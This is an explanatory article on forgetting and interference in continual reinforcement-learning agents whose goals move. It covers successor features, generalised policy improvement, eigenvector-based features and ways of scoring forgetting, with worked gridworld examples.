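# Forgetting and interference in reinforcement-learning agents that adapt to changed rewards

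## Adapting to a new reward without relearning everything

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. In continual reinforcement learning, the task changes while the agent is still learning. Researchers often study this in mazes and gridworlds, where the agent moves from one cell of a grid to a neighbouring cell at each step.

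Suppose an agent learns to reach a goal in the north-east corner of a maze. The goal then moves to the south-west corner, the agent learns the new route, and later the goal moves back. The walls stay the same throughout. In *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features*, Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz (2026) built an experiment on this pattern, using a grid with 84 free cells and two goal locations. The agent spends 250,000 steps with each goal and then goes through both again. The second exposure measures how much the agent retained from the first.

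An agent that stores the layout separately from the reward should need little relearning when an earlier goal returns. Some agents do store the two separately, but their knowledge of the layout is itself a set of learned quantities, which learning about a new goal can damage.

### Action values, and what they mix together

The usual formal description of a maze is a Markov decision process, which consists of states (the cells), actions (the moves), transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on. An agent that has learned its action values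 can act greedily by picking the action with the highest value.

Q-learning estimates these values from experience alone. After a step from s to s′ that brought reward r, the agent adjusts one number:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

α is the learning rate, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracketed term is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the old estimate and a new one that combines the reward just received with the agent's estimate for the next state.

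In a small maze, the values fit in a table with one entry per state-action pair. Each entry combines how far away the reward is with how large it is, and the agent can't recover either one from the entry. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) explain in *Predictive representations* that a local change in the world therefore produces a non-local change in stored values. If one goal moves, entries all over the maze need correcting.

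Tables are impractical when the agent's observations are images. A deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network that takes an image and outputs one value per action. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the same temporal-difference error, with the help of a replay buffer and a target network. The replay buffer stores past transitions (state, action, reward, next state), and each training step draws a random batch from it, so the network doesn't learn only from the last few cells the agent visited. The target network is an older copy of the network that the algorithm refreshes occasionally. It supplies the value estimate for the next state, so the target doesn't shift with every update.

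The same weights now encode both the walls and the goal. The replay buffer is of limited help once the goal has moved, because the old records contradict the new ones. The same step into the north-east corner carries a reward of 1 in the early records and 0 in the later ones. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues gave their DQN a buffer of 100,000 transitions and emptied it at each change of goal. Even if they had not emptied it, 250,000 steps at the second goal would have replaced every record of the first.

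### Storing the dynamics apart from the reward

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed describing a state by what tends to follow it. The result, the successor representation, is a table of how often, discounted over time, the agent will visit each state from each starting point under a given policy. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues write it over state-action pairs. If P is the matrix of probabilities of going from one pair to the next under the policy, then

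M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

and the action values are Q = Mw, where w lists the expected immediate reward of each pair. Only w refers to reward.

A small example is a corridor of three cells, A, B and C from left to right. The agent always moves right, collects any reward on arriving in a cell, and ends the episode at C, with γ set to 0.9. The two state-action pairs that matter are moving right from A to B and moving right from B to C. The matrix P contains a single 1, for the transition from the first pair to the second, and inverting I − γP gives the two middle columns below.

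| Start | Discounted arrivals at B | Discounted arrivals at C | Value if C pays 1 | Value if B pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When the reward moves from C to B, w changes from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the value of A goes from 0.9 to 1. The agent has learned nothing new about movement, and had no need to. (Carvalho and colleagues count arrivals at states instead of pairs, which changes the formula to M = P(I − γP)⁻¹, with P now running between states. The corridor still gives 1 and 0.9.)

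A Q-learner in the same corridor needs two passes to correct its values after the change, assuming α is 1, so that each update replaces the old value completely. On the first pass, the agent steps from A to B, receives 1, and adds 0.9 times its stored value for B, which is still 1 because C used to give a reward. It therefore sets A to 1.9. It then steps to C, receives nothing, and sets B to 0. On the second pass, it sets A to the correct value of 1. The agent with the successor representation needs only one pass, to learn that B now gives a reward and C doesn't. The difference is small here, but in a long corridor it grows with distance, because one-step Q-learning propagates a reward back by about one cell per pass.

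The example favors the successor representation in two ways. First, the best policy stays the same, so M, which is valid only for the policy that produced it, still applies. Second, the episode still ends at C. In many gridworlds, including that of Côté-Gauthier and colleagues, reaching the goal ends the episode, so moving the goal also changes the transitions slightly. A change in the transitions requires more relearning. Carvalho and colleagues note that a new wall forces corrections throughout M, much as a new goal does in a table of action values.

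Size is another obstacle. The grid with 84 free cells and four actions has 336 state-action pairs, so M has 336 × 336 entries, nearly 113,000 numbers for a very small maze. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of states with a shorter list of base features, written φ: a vector of numbers describing a state or a state-action pair, from which the immediate reward follows as a weighted sum, r = φ·w. The vector w holds the reward weights. The successor features ψ are the discounted sum of base features that the agent expects to meet under its policy, and

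Q = ψ·w

With one base feature per pair, this is the successor representation again. Barreto and colleagues give the example of an animal that values food and water differently depending on whether it is hungry or thirsty. The food and water along each path stay the same, and only the weights change.

The agent also learns the two factors differently. It fits w by ordinary regression of observed rewards on features, and it learns ψ with a temporal-difference rule like the one for values, using the features in place of the reward. Barreto and colleagues thought this division could help when only the reward or only the dynamics changes, because the agent would have to relearn only the affected factor.

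### Four different failures

Connectionist modellers encountered the underlying problem of forgetting around the end of the 1980s. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reviews the experiment that made it notorious. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one until it knew them all, and then trained it on the 17 that contain a two. Within five trials of the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after ten trials and zero by the fifteenth. French attributes this forgetting to the network's single set of shared weights, which also allows such networks to generalise.

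Forgetting here means losing performance on an earlier task after learning a later one. The maze agent has forgotten if, after learning the south-west goal, it has to find its way from scratch when the north-east goal returns. Agents without neural networks can forget too. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2026) trained tabular Q-learners to reach a goal on a graph, then trained them on a second task and tested them on the first. They forgot by widely varying amounts, and a hundred trials gave no significant evidence that task similarity independently affected forgetting. Tabular learners forget because learning the second task overwrites the same table entries. A network can also appear to forget more than it has. French describes cases in which a network failed on every old item but relearned them very quickly.

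Interference occurs when an update for one state or task damages what the agent has learned about another. In *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested agents in a maze with two unconnected rooms, each 20 × 20 cells. The goal was at the bottom right in one room and at the top left in the other, and the agent always knew which room it was in. A third of the way through training, they moved a DQN from the first room to the second, and its performance in the first collapsed. A linear Q-learner whose fixed features did not overlap between the rooms kept its performance in the first while it learned in the second. The first room had not changed, so the DQN's decline there came from sharing weights between the rooms.

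Interference and forgetting usually occur together, but not always. An update may distort the values in a distant corridor, but if the best action there still has the highest value, the agent's behaviour doesn't get worse. Interference can also arise within a single task, because an exploring agent sees many similar states in a row and its targets change as it learns. Many researchers believe that replay buffers and target networks reduce interference, though *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (2020) adds that this is hard to test without an agreed measure.

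Negative transfer occurs when earlier learning makes a new task harder to learn. An agent that has learned to turn left at a junction may take longer than an untrained agent to find a goal on the right, because it now rarely turns right. *Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2024) reports a severe case in simulated robot manipulation. Two standard algorithms learned a task called push-wall almost perfectly from scratch in 3 million steps. When they learned another task, sweep-into, first, both failed completely at push-wall, even though every weight could still change.

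Loss of plasticity is a more general decline in the capacity to learn anything new. In a maze whose goal has moved several hundred times, for example, an agent that mastered the tenth location quickly might now be unable to master any location. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed something similar in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, using a simulated ant-like robot trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. They changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, and the robot walked well until the first change and then worse and worse. When they held the friction constant, performance improved for about 3 million steps and then still collapsed, so the decline doesn't require a changing task.

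Negative transfer and loss of plasticity overlap more than their names suggest. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) defines loss of plasticity as the difference in final error between a used network and a freshly initialised one after both train on the latest task. The robot that failed at push-wall would meet that definition too. Ahn and colleagues distinguish the two using a third task, window-close, on which the same networks did far better. Networks that had simply lost their ability to learn should not have managed this, so the failure came from the particular pair of tasks.

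In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) treat forgetting and loss of plasticity as opposing failures, and note that an agent can look stable because it has stopped updating. They also describe a "stability gap", in which performance on old tasks drops sharply during a transition and later recovers.

### What an agent with successor features can lose

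An agent that computes Q = ψ·w from learned features can forget the reward weights, the successor features or the base features.

The reward weights are the most vulnerable to forgetting. An agent with a single vector w overwrites the weights for the north-east goal as it learns the south-west one. A regression on a few rewards restores the old weights, provided the agent comes across the north-east goal again. Some of the drop in reward when a goal moves back has a cause other than forgetting. Even an agent with a perfect memory will keep walking to the goal's previous location unless it receives some signal that the goal has moved.

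Successor features depend on the agent's policy, so they change when the policy changes. If the reward in the corridor moved to A and the agent learned to walk left, its expected arrivals at C would fall to 0. It would then have to relearn the old successor features unless it had stored a copy.

Damage to the base features is the most serious kind, because w and ψ are both defined in terms of them. Suppose the two features in the corridor switched places, so that the one that used to mark arrival at C now marked arrival at B. The stored weights (0, 1) would then assign the reward to B instead of C, and the agent would misjudge the corridor even though its weights had not changed. Networks that learn their features from images are vulnerable to this. *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) introduced Simple SF, which trains both φ and ψ on the error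 in predicted value, and the target for that prediction includes the reward. A new reward therefore still affects the base features through training, even though the formula separates reward from dynamics.

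## What theory guarantees when only the reward changes

### New values from new weights

Successor features give exact values for a new reward under three conditions: the dynamics are the same as before, the agent follows the same policy, and the new reward is a weighted sum of the base features. Barreto and colleagues derive this in a few lines. Every reward in the discounted sum equals φ·w with the same w, so the weights come out of the sum:

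Q^π(s, a) = E^π[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …] = E^π[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]·w = ψ^π(s, a)·w

The superscript π marks the policy the agent follows after its first action. Once an agent that knows ψ^π learns the new w, it has the correct new values in every cell, including those it hasn't visited since the change.

A designer can meet the condition on the reward by including the reward itself among the features, but only for rewards the designer foresaw. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) gives the example of a reward that peaks near some preferred value of a feature and falls off on both sides. A weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily with the feature, so the error can be large. Learning the features from data doesn't remove the problem. Carvalho and colleagues note that several common methods, such as training features to reconstruct the observation, do not guarantee a linear relationship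 with reward. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the need for pre-defined reward features as one of the method's two main limitations.

Small errors in the predicted reward also add up along the agent's path. If the prediction is off by at most δ at every step, the value can be off by as much as δ(1 + γ + γ² + …), which is δ/(1 − γ). That is ten times the reward error when γ is 0.9, and a hundred times when γ is 0.99. *Continual Auxiliary Task Learning* (McLeod, Lo and colleagues, 2022) proves a version for average squared errors, with a factor of 1/(1 − γ)². The paper states the result for any weighting that gives every state a positive weight, but a step in the proof holds in general only if the weights match how often the policy visits each state in the long run.

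### How fast the agent can relearn the weights

McLeod and colleagues also prove that separating the reward from the successor features speeds up learning after the reward changes. Once the agent knows ψ, it only has to learn w by regression, and the squared error in the values after T samples shrinks in proportion to (log T)/T. Without ψ, the agent has to solve a harder problem, in which each estimate depends on other estimates, and the error bound shrinks no faster than 1/√T. Ignoring constants, 10,000 samples give values of about 0.0009 with ψ and 0.01 without it.

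The proof assumes that the successor features are already accurate, that the reward is exactly linear in the features, and that the policy whose values the agent estimates never changes. The samples may come from a different policy, but the agent must know that policy's action probabilities to correct for the difference. All T samples come from after the reward changes, so the result covers recovery from a single change. Only the experiments address continuous drift.

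Those experiments used a T-shaped maze with four goals and a fixed shortest-path policy for each. The agent had to predict the discounted reward of every policy. Two goals gave constant rewards, drawn from between −10 and 10 at the start of each run. The third gave a noisy reward with a mean of 1 and a variance of 25, and the reward at the fourth drifted in small random steps. While learning, the agent repeatedly walked from a random starting cell to the nearest goal.

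Over 30 runs, the learner with successor features predicted the payoffs more accurately than a temporal-difference learner without them. The advantage was largest late in training, when the learner mainly had to track the drifting payoff. A third method, least-squares temporal-difference learning, did much worse. McLeod and colleagues think this is because it weights old payoffs as heavily as recent ones.

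In a continuous version of the maze, adding a replay buffer made the ordinary temporal-difference learner worse, because the buffer kept presenting outdated rewards. The learner with successor features improved, since it used replay only to learn the features ψ and learned the rewards from fresh experience. This is a practical argument for learning ψ separately from the rewards when an agent's goals change, because the recorded transitions remain accurate.

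The advantage depended on the features. In the continuous maze, each goal had its own indicator that was 1 at that goal and 0 elsewhere. Regression gave small non-zero rewards to cells along the way that shared features with cells near a goal, and the successor features summed these rewards over the whole path. The predictions could then be worse than those of the ordinary learner. In a related test where the agent also learned where to go, replacing hand-made features with about three times as many overlapping ones prevented it from learning an effective policy.

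### The old goal inside the successor features

The four policies in that experiment never changed, but an agent whose goal has moved needs a new policy. A five-cell maze shows the difficulty. The agent starts at a junction, J, with cells L1 and then L2 to the left, and R1 and then R2 to the right. From J it can go left or right, and from L1 or R1 it can go on to the end of the arm or back to J. The episode ends when the agent reaches L2 or R2, whether or not there is a reward there, so moving the goal doesn't change the dynamics. The agent receives any reward when it enters a cell, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

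The old goal is at L2, so the agent has learned to go left from J, on from L1 to L2, and back from R1 toward J. Then the reward moves to R2, and the agent somehow learns the new weights perfectly.

| Policy behind the successor features | First move from J | Discounted arrivals at L2 | Discounted arrivals at R2 | Value when R2 pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, towards L2 | Left | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
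| Old, towards L2 | Right | 0.729 | 0 | 0 |
| New, towards R2 | Left | 0 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| New, towards R2 | Right | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Under the old policy, an agent that steps right from J turns round at R1 and walks to L2. It never reaches R2, so both moves have a value of 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer the right one. Both values are exact for taking one step and then following the old policy, which is all that ψ^π describes. After the agent relearns its successor features for the new policy, going right is worth 0.9.

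Relearning works backwards from the goal. At R1, moving to R2 gives an immediate reward of 1 regardless of later actions, so a greedy agent at R1 continues to R2 instead of turning back. Its successor features at J can then change to reflect that choice. In a longer arm, the correction moves back roughly one cell at a time, much as a new reward does in one-step Q-learning. In *Better transfer learning with inferred successor maps*, Madarasz (2019) describes the consequence for larger mazes, where the representation still implicitly encodes the earlier rewards, so the agent may keep visiting old goals or take poor routes to new ones.

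Some randomness in the old policy helps. If the agent had chosen its action at random a tenth of the time while it learned its successor features, it would occasionally have continued from R1 to R2. Going right from J would then be worth about 0.047, compared with 0.0001 for going left, so a greedy agent with exact values would turn right. But 0.047 is a small margin for a learned estimate, and each additional cell in the arm divides it by roughly twenty.

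Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point with two small decision processes that differ only in the reward on two transitions. This difference changes the best action in one state, and therefore the successor features of the state before it. They conclude that successor features learned for one task can only initialise the search for the best policy in another.

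Their experiments suggest that the initialisation helps. They used a 10 × 10 gridworld and compared successor features with a form of Q-learning, both with tables large enough to represent everything exactly. In one experiment, the start and the goal moved by one cell every 400 episodes. The agent with successor features lost much less performance at each move than the Q-learner, and did better when it kept its successor features than when it reset all its weights. In a harder experiment, the goal moved to a different corner every 100 episodes. The average episode took 34.5 steps with successor features and 99.5 steps with Q-learning. Both agents went back to almost entirely random actions each time the goal moved and then became greedier again, so they had a signal that the task had changed and plenty of exploration.

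The agent with successor features took random actions a constant 30% of the time, and the goal moved to a different corner every 400 episodes. The agent learned only the first goal. It solved that task easily whenever it came back but ran into the limit of 200 steps per episode at the other corners, so it would score very well if measured only by retention. Lehnert and colleagues attribute the failure to gradient descent, which could not adjust the successor features to the new corner. But an agent that rarely reaches the new goal also gets few rewards from which to learn w, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

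### Keeping a library of policies

If successor features are valid for only one policy, the agent can store several sets. Barreto and colleagues call their rule for using them generalised policy improvement. The agent evaluates every stored policy on the new reward, which takes one multiplication by w per policy, and in each state it picks the action with the highest value under any of them:

π(s) = the action a that maximises max_i Q^{π_i}(s, a)

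In the five-cell maze, suppose an agent has stored a policy for each arm. At the junction, the left policy gives values of 0 for turning left and 0 for turning right, while the right policy gives 0.729 and 0.9, so the agent turns right. The combined policy can also do better than every stored policy. If both ends give a reward of 1, the left policy gets 1 from L1 but only 0.81 from R1, because it has to walk back past the junction. The right policy gets 1 from R1 but only 0.81 from L1. The combined policy goes to the nearer end, so it gets 1 from either cell.

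Barreto and colleagues prove that the new policy is never worse than the best stored one, apart from a penalty for errors. If every stored action value is within ε of the truth, then for all states and actions

Q^π(s, a) ≥ max_i Q^{π_i}(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

To see why, suppose ε is 0 and the agent uses the new rule for one step, then follows whichever stored policy is best from the state it reaches. It does at least as well as any stored policy would have done from the start, because it could have chosen to follow that policy throughout. The same argument applies at each later step, so using the new rule at every step also gives a return at least as high as any stored policy's.

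A second theorem compares the new policy with the best possible one for the task. Write w for the new reward weights, w_j for the weights of the j-th stored task, and φ_max for the length of the longest base-feature vector. If each stored policy is optimal for its own task, then

Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε)

where Q* is the value of the best policy. The proof first shows that if two rewards differ by at most δ anywhere, a policy that is optimal for one loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) on the other. The distance between the weights then limits δ.

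When a task returns unchanged, the distance is 0 and the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). An agent therefore forgets nothing if its successor features for the old policy are still accurate and it has relearned the old weights. This is the strongest theoretical argument that such agents can retain old tasks.

For new goals, the second bound is often too loose to be useful. In the five-cell maze, with one feature for arriving at each end, the old weights are (1, 0) and the new ones are (0, 1). The distance between them is 1.41, and the bound for an agent that has stored only the left policy is about 28, although no return in the maze exceeds 1. The bound falls below 1 only if the distance is less than 0.05, as when the reward at L2 drops from 1 to 0.96. With one feature per cell, moving the goal to the next cell gives the same distance as moving it across the maze, even though Lehnert and colleagues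 found small moves much easier. Barreto and colleagues recognise that the distance depends on the features, but leave open how to choose features so that nearby weights correspond to similar policies.

This matters for memory too, because the same distance has been suggested as a way to manage a full library. The agent would store a new policy only if its weights are far enough from all the stored ones, or would overwrite the stored policy whose weights are nearest. If all goals are equally far apart, this rule can't identify which policy would be least harmful to lose.

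The theorems take ε, the error in the stored values, as given, but forgetting can increase it. If each policy has its own table, learning a new policy doesn't change the old entries, but if one network produces all the successor features, an update for the new task can damage the stored ones, and the theorems don't limit how much. With γ at 0.9, the penalty is 20ε, so in the five-cell maze an error of 0.05 already makes the guarantee empty. *SF-DQN* (2024) analyses convergence when deep networks learn the successor features, but leaves learning the base features with a network to future work.

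Overestimates do more harm than underestimates because the rule picks the action with the highest estimated value. An overestimate for one stored policy can decide the action even if every other estimate is right. To address this, Barreto and colleagues keep training whichever stored successor features determined the choice. This training requires reconstructing what that policy would do, so they also keep each policy's old reward weights.

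Madarasz raises a different objection, which applies even with exact values. A policy tuned closely to a nearby old goal may never pass through the new one, so its value is 0. A less specialized policy that wanders over the whole maze has a small positive value, so the agent prefers it, although the first would be a better starting point for learning. The improvement theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that the agent does at least as well as its stored policies on the new task, and they may all do badly.

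Both theorems also assume that the dynamics, such as the layout of walls, stay the same. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends the second theorem to stored tasks with different dynamics. Its bound has two additional terms, which vanish when all tasks share the same dynamics. One is small if at least one stored task resembles the new one in both reward and dynamics. The other depends on the stored task whose dynamics differ most from the new task's, because any stored policy can determine the action. An agent that keeps policies from an old layout can therefore lose the guarantee for a new one, even if it has also stored a suitable policy.

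They tested the method on a 3 × 4 grid in which the agent sometimes slips sideways, and gave the agents the true reward and slip probability of each test task. The full method chose the best action in 93.6% of states on average, compared with 86.7% for a successor-feature agent with no separate description of the dynamics. Of the four agents, a version trained on varying slip probabilities but only one per-step reward had the largest value errors, but it had the second-highest share of best actions, at 91.3%. Bounds on value errors can therefore overstate how badly an agent will act, because its choices depend only on how it ranks the actions.

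### Keeping one policy fixed

A library grows with the number of tasks. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues avoid this growth by computing successor features for a single fixed policy and choosing base features that make the computation trivial.

They start from the matrix P of transition probabilities between state-action pairs under that policy. Applying P to a base feature gives, for each pair, the feature's expected value one step later. For most features, the result is a different pattern over the maze. An eigenvector is a pattern that P only rescales, by a factor λ called its eigenvalue, so that Pφ_i = λ_iφ_i. After k steps the factor is λ_i^k, and the discounted sum becomes a geometric series:

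ψ_i = φ_i + γPφ_i + γ²P²φ_i + … = φ_i (1 + γλ_i + γ²λ_i² + …) = φ_i / (1 − γλ_i)

The series converges because no eigenvalue of P has magnitude above 1 and γ is below 1. Each successor feature is its base feature times a constant, so the agent doesn't need to learn ψ. The action values are Q = Σ w_iφ_i/(1 − γλ_i), and the agent only has to learn w.

The five-cell maze is small enough to check this by hand. If the fixed policy is a random walk that picks each of the two available moves half the time, the transition matrix for the cells where the agent acts (L1, J and R1) has three eigenvectors.

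| L1 | J | R1 | λ | 1/(1 − 0.9λ) | Weight if R2 pays 1 | Weight if L2 pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 | 2.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −1.41 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.61 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

With the goal at R2, the expected reward of the next move is 0.5 at R1 and 0 elsewhere, and the weights in the sixth column reproduce these rewards. Multiplying each eigenvector by its constant and its weight and adding the results gives values of 0.17 at L1, 0.38 at J and 0.67 at R1. Going right from J is worth 0.9 × 0.67, or 0.60, and going left is worth 0.15. When the goal moves to L2, one weight changes sign, and the values at L1 and R1 swap.

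This calculation uses states and compares moves by looking one step ahead, so the agent must know where each move leads. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues instead define their features over state-action pairs, which lets the agent compute action values directly. They show that using features of states alone, with separate reward weights for each action, can fail badly. If the goal has walls on two of its four sides, two of the actions never lead onto it. Regression gives those actions weights of zero, so their value is zero in every cell of the maze.

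The formula is exact for true eigenvectors, but the agents in their experiments use approximations. The matrix P is generally not symmetric, and its eigenvectors may not be real, so the researchers substitute a walk that follows each transition forwards or backwards with equal probability. They also keep only 128 of the 336 eigenvectors, those that vary most slowly over the maze. The agents' return stayed slightly below the maximum across changes of goal, and Côté-Gauthier and colleagues attribute the gap to these approximations and to learning w online.

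The agent uses the fixed policy, called the reference policy, only for calculation. It acts greedily on that policy's values, so its behaviour changes with every new w while the features and constants stay the same. This is one step of policy improvement over the reference policy. Usually, an agent would then evaluate the improved policy, improve it again, and repeat until the policy stopped changing.

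With a single positive reward, exact values and deterministic moves, one step of policy improvement is enough for the agent to reach the goal. A cell's value under the reference policy is an average over its actions, so the best action is worth at least that much. If that action doesn't reach the goal immediately, it is worth γ times the next cell's value, so the next cell's value must be at least 1/γ times the current one. Values can't grow by that factor forever, so the agent must eventually reach the goal. In the five-cell maze, the greedy path from L1 to R2 passes through values of 0.17, 0.38 and 0.67.

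The argument requires a positive initial value, so the reference policy must have some chance of reaching the goal from the agent's starting point. A random walk has such a chance in any connected maze, but the old deterministic policy towards L2 has none, and it left the agent stuck at the junction, where both values were zero.

An agent that acts greedily on the random walk's values may reach the goal by a route that isn't the shortest. A random walk easily strays from a short route with many side branches, so a longer route without them can have higher values. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues checked that in their maze the greedy path is a shortest path from every cell, for both goals. Madarasz added walls to a maze so that a successor map for the random walk would not yield the best actions.

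Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measured how often one step of improvement over the random policy is enough. They computed exact tables for 155 deterministic benchmark environments, including 67 based on Atari games and 33 gridworlds. Acting greedily on the random policy's values was optimal in 104 of the 155 (about two thirds), and in 80 of the 95 that PPO solved within 5 million steps. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), found that the same property held approximately in more than half of these environments after randomness was added to the actions.

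It can fail completely when there are penalties. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues describe a mouse in a room with a narrow, lava-walled corridor that leads to a piece of cheese. The reward is 1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for touching the lava, so the best policy is to walk straight through. A random walk in the corridor will probably hit the lava before the cheese, so the corridor has a negative value and the mouse avoids it.

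A version with a one-cell room and a two-cell corridor shows the size of the effect. The random walk chooses among four directions, touching the lava or the cheese ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. Under the random walk, stepping into the corridor is worth −0.63 and walking into a wall of the room is worth −0.44. The greedy mouse therefore walks into the wall forever and earns 0, although going straight to the cheese would earn 0.81. The improvement theorem still holds, because 0 is better than the −0.49 that the random walk earns from the room.

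Relearning the weights w can't free the mouse, because they are already correct. The mouse would need the values of a better policy than the random walk. For this reason, Côté-Gauthier and colleagues removed the lava from their test maze, and they plan to add a network component that learns the values of the policy the agent actually follows. Those values would again depend on the current goal, so the agent would have to relearn them when the goal moves.

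## Measuring forgetting from an agent's behaviour

Researchers usually test whether an agent remembers an old goal by bringing the goal back. In the standard design, the agent goes through four stages in one maze: goal A, goal B, goal A again and goal B again. The first stage measures how fast the agent learns A, and the third measures how much it has retained. The fourth stage repeats the retention test for B, which the agent first encountered when it already knew where the walls were.

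Researchers have to decide when a stage ends. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues ended each stage after a fixed number of steps. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, used the same four-stage pattern for image classification, but ended a stage only when the learner had held a running accuracy of 90% for five consecutive steps. A fixed length gives every learner the same amount of training on B, but a slow learner may leave stage 1 having learned little that it could forget. Requiring a set accuracy avoids that problem, but a fast learner then spends less time on B and has less opportunity to overwrite A.

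Two cycles may also be too few. Poole, Quinn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Forget the Critic* that further cycles can amplify forgetting or reveal a resistance to it that a single pass doesn't show. They note that many studies of forgetting stop after one or two cycles.

### One table, several scores

Most scores come from one table. At the end of each stage, the experimenter pauses training and tests the agent on every task, including any it hasn't trained on yet. The entry R(i, j) is the agent's performance on task j after stage i. In this invented example, performance is the share of test episodes in which the agent reaches the goal.

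| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After stage 1 (trained on A) | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| After stage 2 (trained on B) | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| After stage 3 (trained on A) | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| After stage 4 (trained on B) | 0.35 | 0.95 |

The first two stages are enough to define four common scores. N is the number of tasks, here 2, and b is the performance of an untrained agent.

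| Score | Formula | Value after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting of task j | R(j, j) − R(N, j) | 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 for A |
| Backward transfer to task j | R(N, j) − R(j, j) | −0.65 for A |
| Forward transfer to task j | R(j − 1, j) − b | 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 for B |
| Final average performance | mean of R(N, j) over all tasks | (0.30 + 0.95)/2 = 0.625 |

Papers calculate forgetting differently, which makes their scores hard to compare, especially for short task sequences. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) measures forgetting from the best earlier score on a task instead of the score straight after training. The two measures differ if one later task improved performance on A before another reduced it. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets a floor of zero, so an agent that improves on an old task doesn't get a negative forgetting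 score. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, averages forgetting over all N tasks, including the last, whose forgetting is zero by definition. In the two-task example, this would give an average of 0.325 instead of 0.65.

The formulas also become ambiguous when tasks return. After stage 4, "straight after training on A" could mean stage 1 or stage 3. Poole and colleagues therefore stop separating forward from backward transfer and score the effect of each stage on each task:

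Final Transfer = [R(i, j) − R(i − 1, j)] / |best score on task j|

In the example, stage 2 has an effect of −0.68 on A, and stage 4 has an effect of −0.63. Their second score, Worst Transfer, replaces R(i, j) with the lowest score on task j at any test during the stage, so it can reveal temporary losses that don't show up in scores taken only at the end of a stage. If success on A had fallen to 0.05 halfway through stage 2 and then recovered to 0.30, Worst Transfer would be −0.95, while Final Transfer would still be −0.68.

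Forward transfer has a second meaning, based on the area under the learning curve. Wołczyk and colleagues take the average success rate over the whole period of training on a task, call it AUC, and compare it with AUC_b, the same average for an agent that learns only that task from scratch:

Forward transfer = (AUC − AUC_b) / (1 − AUC_b)

If an agent trained from scratch averages 0.6 at goal B and an agent that has already learned A averages 0.8, forward transfer is 0.5. The maximum is 1, but there is no fixed minimum. For example, if the agent trained from scratch averages 0.9 and the other averages 0, forward transfer is −9.

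*A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* warns against conflating the two meanings, and they can easily give different results in a maze. An agent that has just learned to reach goal A still walks to A, so it scores badly on goal B before any training there, however well it knows the walls. Its knowledge of the walls can affect the score only after it has had a chance to find the new goal. For agents with successor features, the area under the learning curve is therefore more informative than the score before training.

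### Large forgetting, fast relearning

The table doesn't show how long the agent takes to recover. To measure this, researchers set a threshold, such as 90% success, and count the steps the agent needs to reach it the first time it trains on a task (T₁) and the second time (T₂). The saving is 1 − T₂/T₁. Suppose the invented agent needed 50,000 steps to learn A in stage 1 and 10,000 in stage 3. Its saving is 80%, although its forgetting score for A was 0.65.

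The two numbers differ because one measures how well the agent performs before any new learning, and the other measures how much learning it needs to perform well again. An agent with successor features can fail the first test completely and still do very well on the second. In the three-cell corridor, such an agent corrected its reward weights in a single pass.

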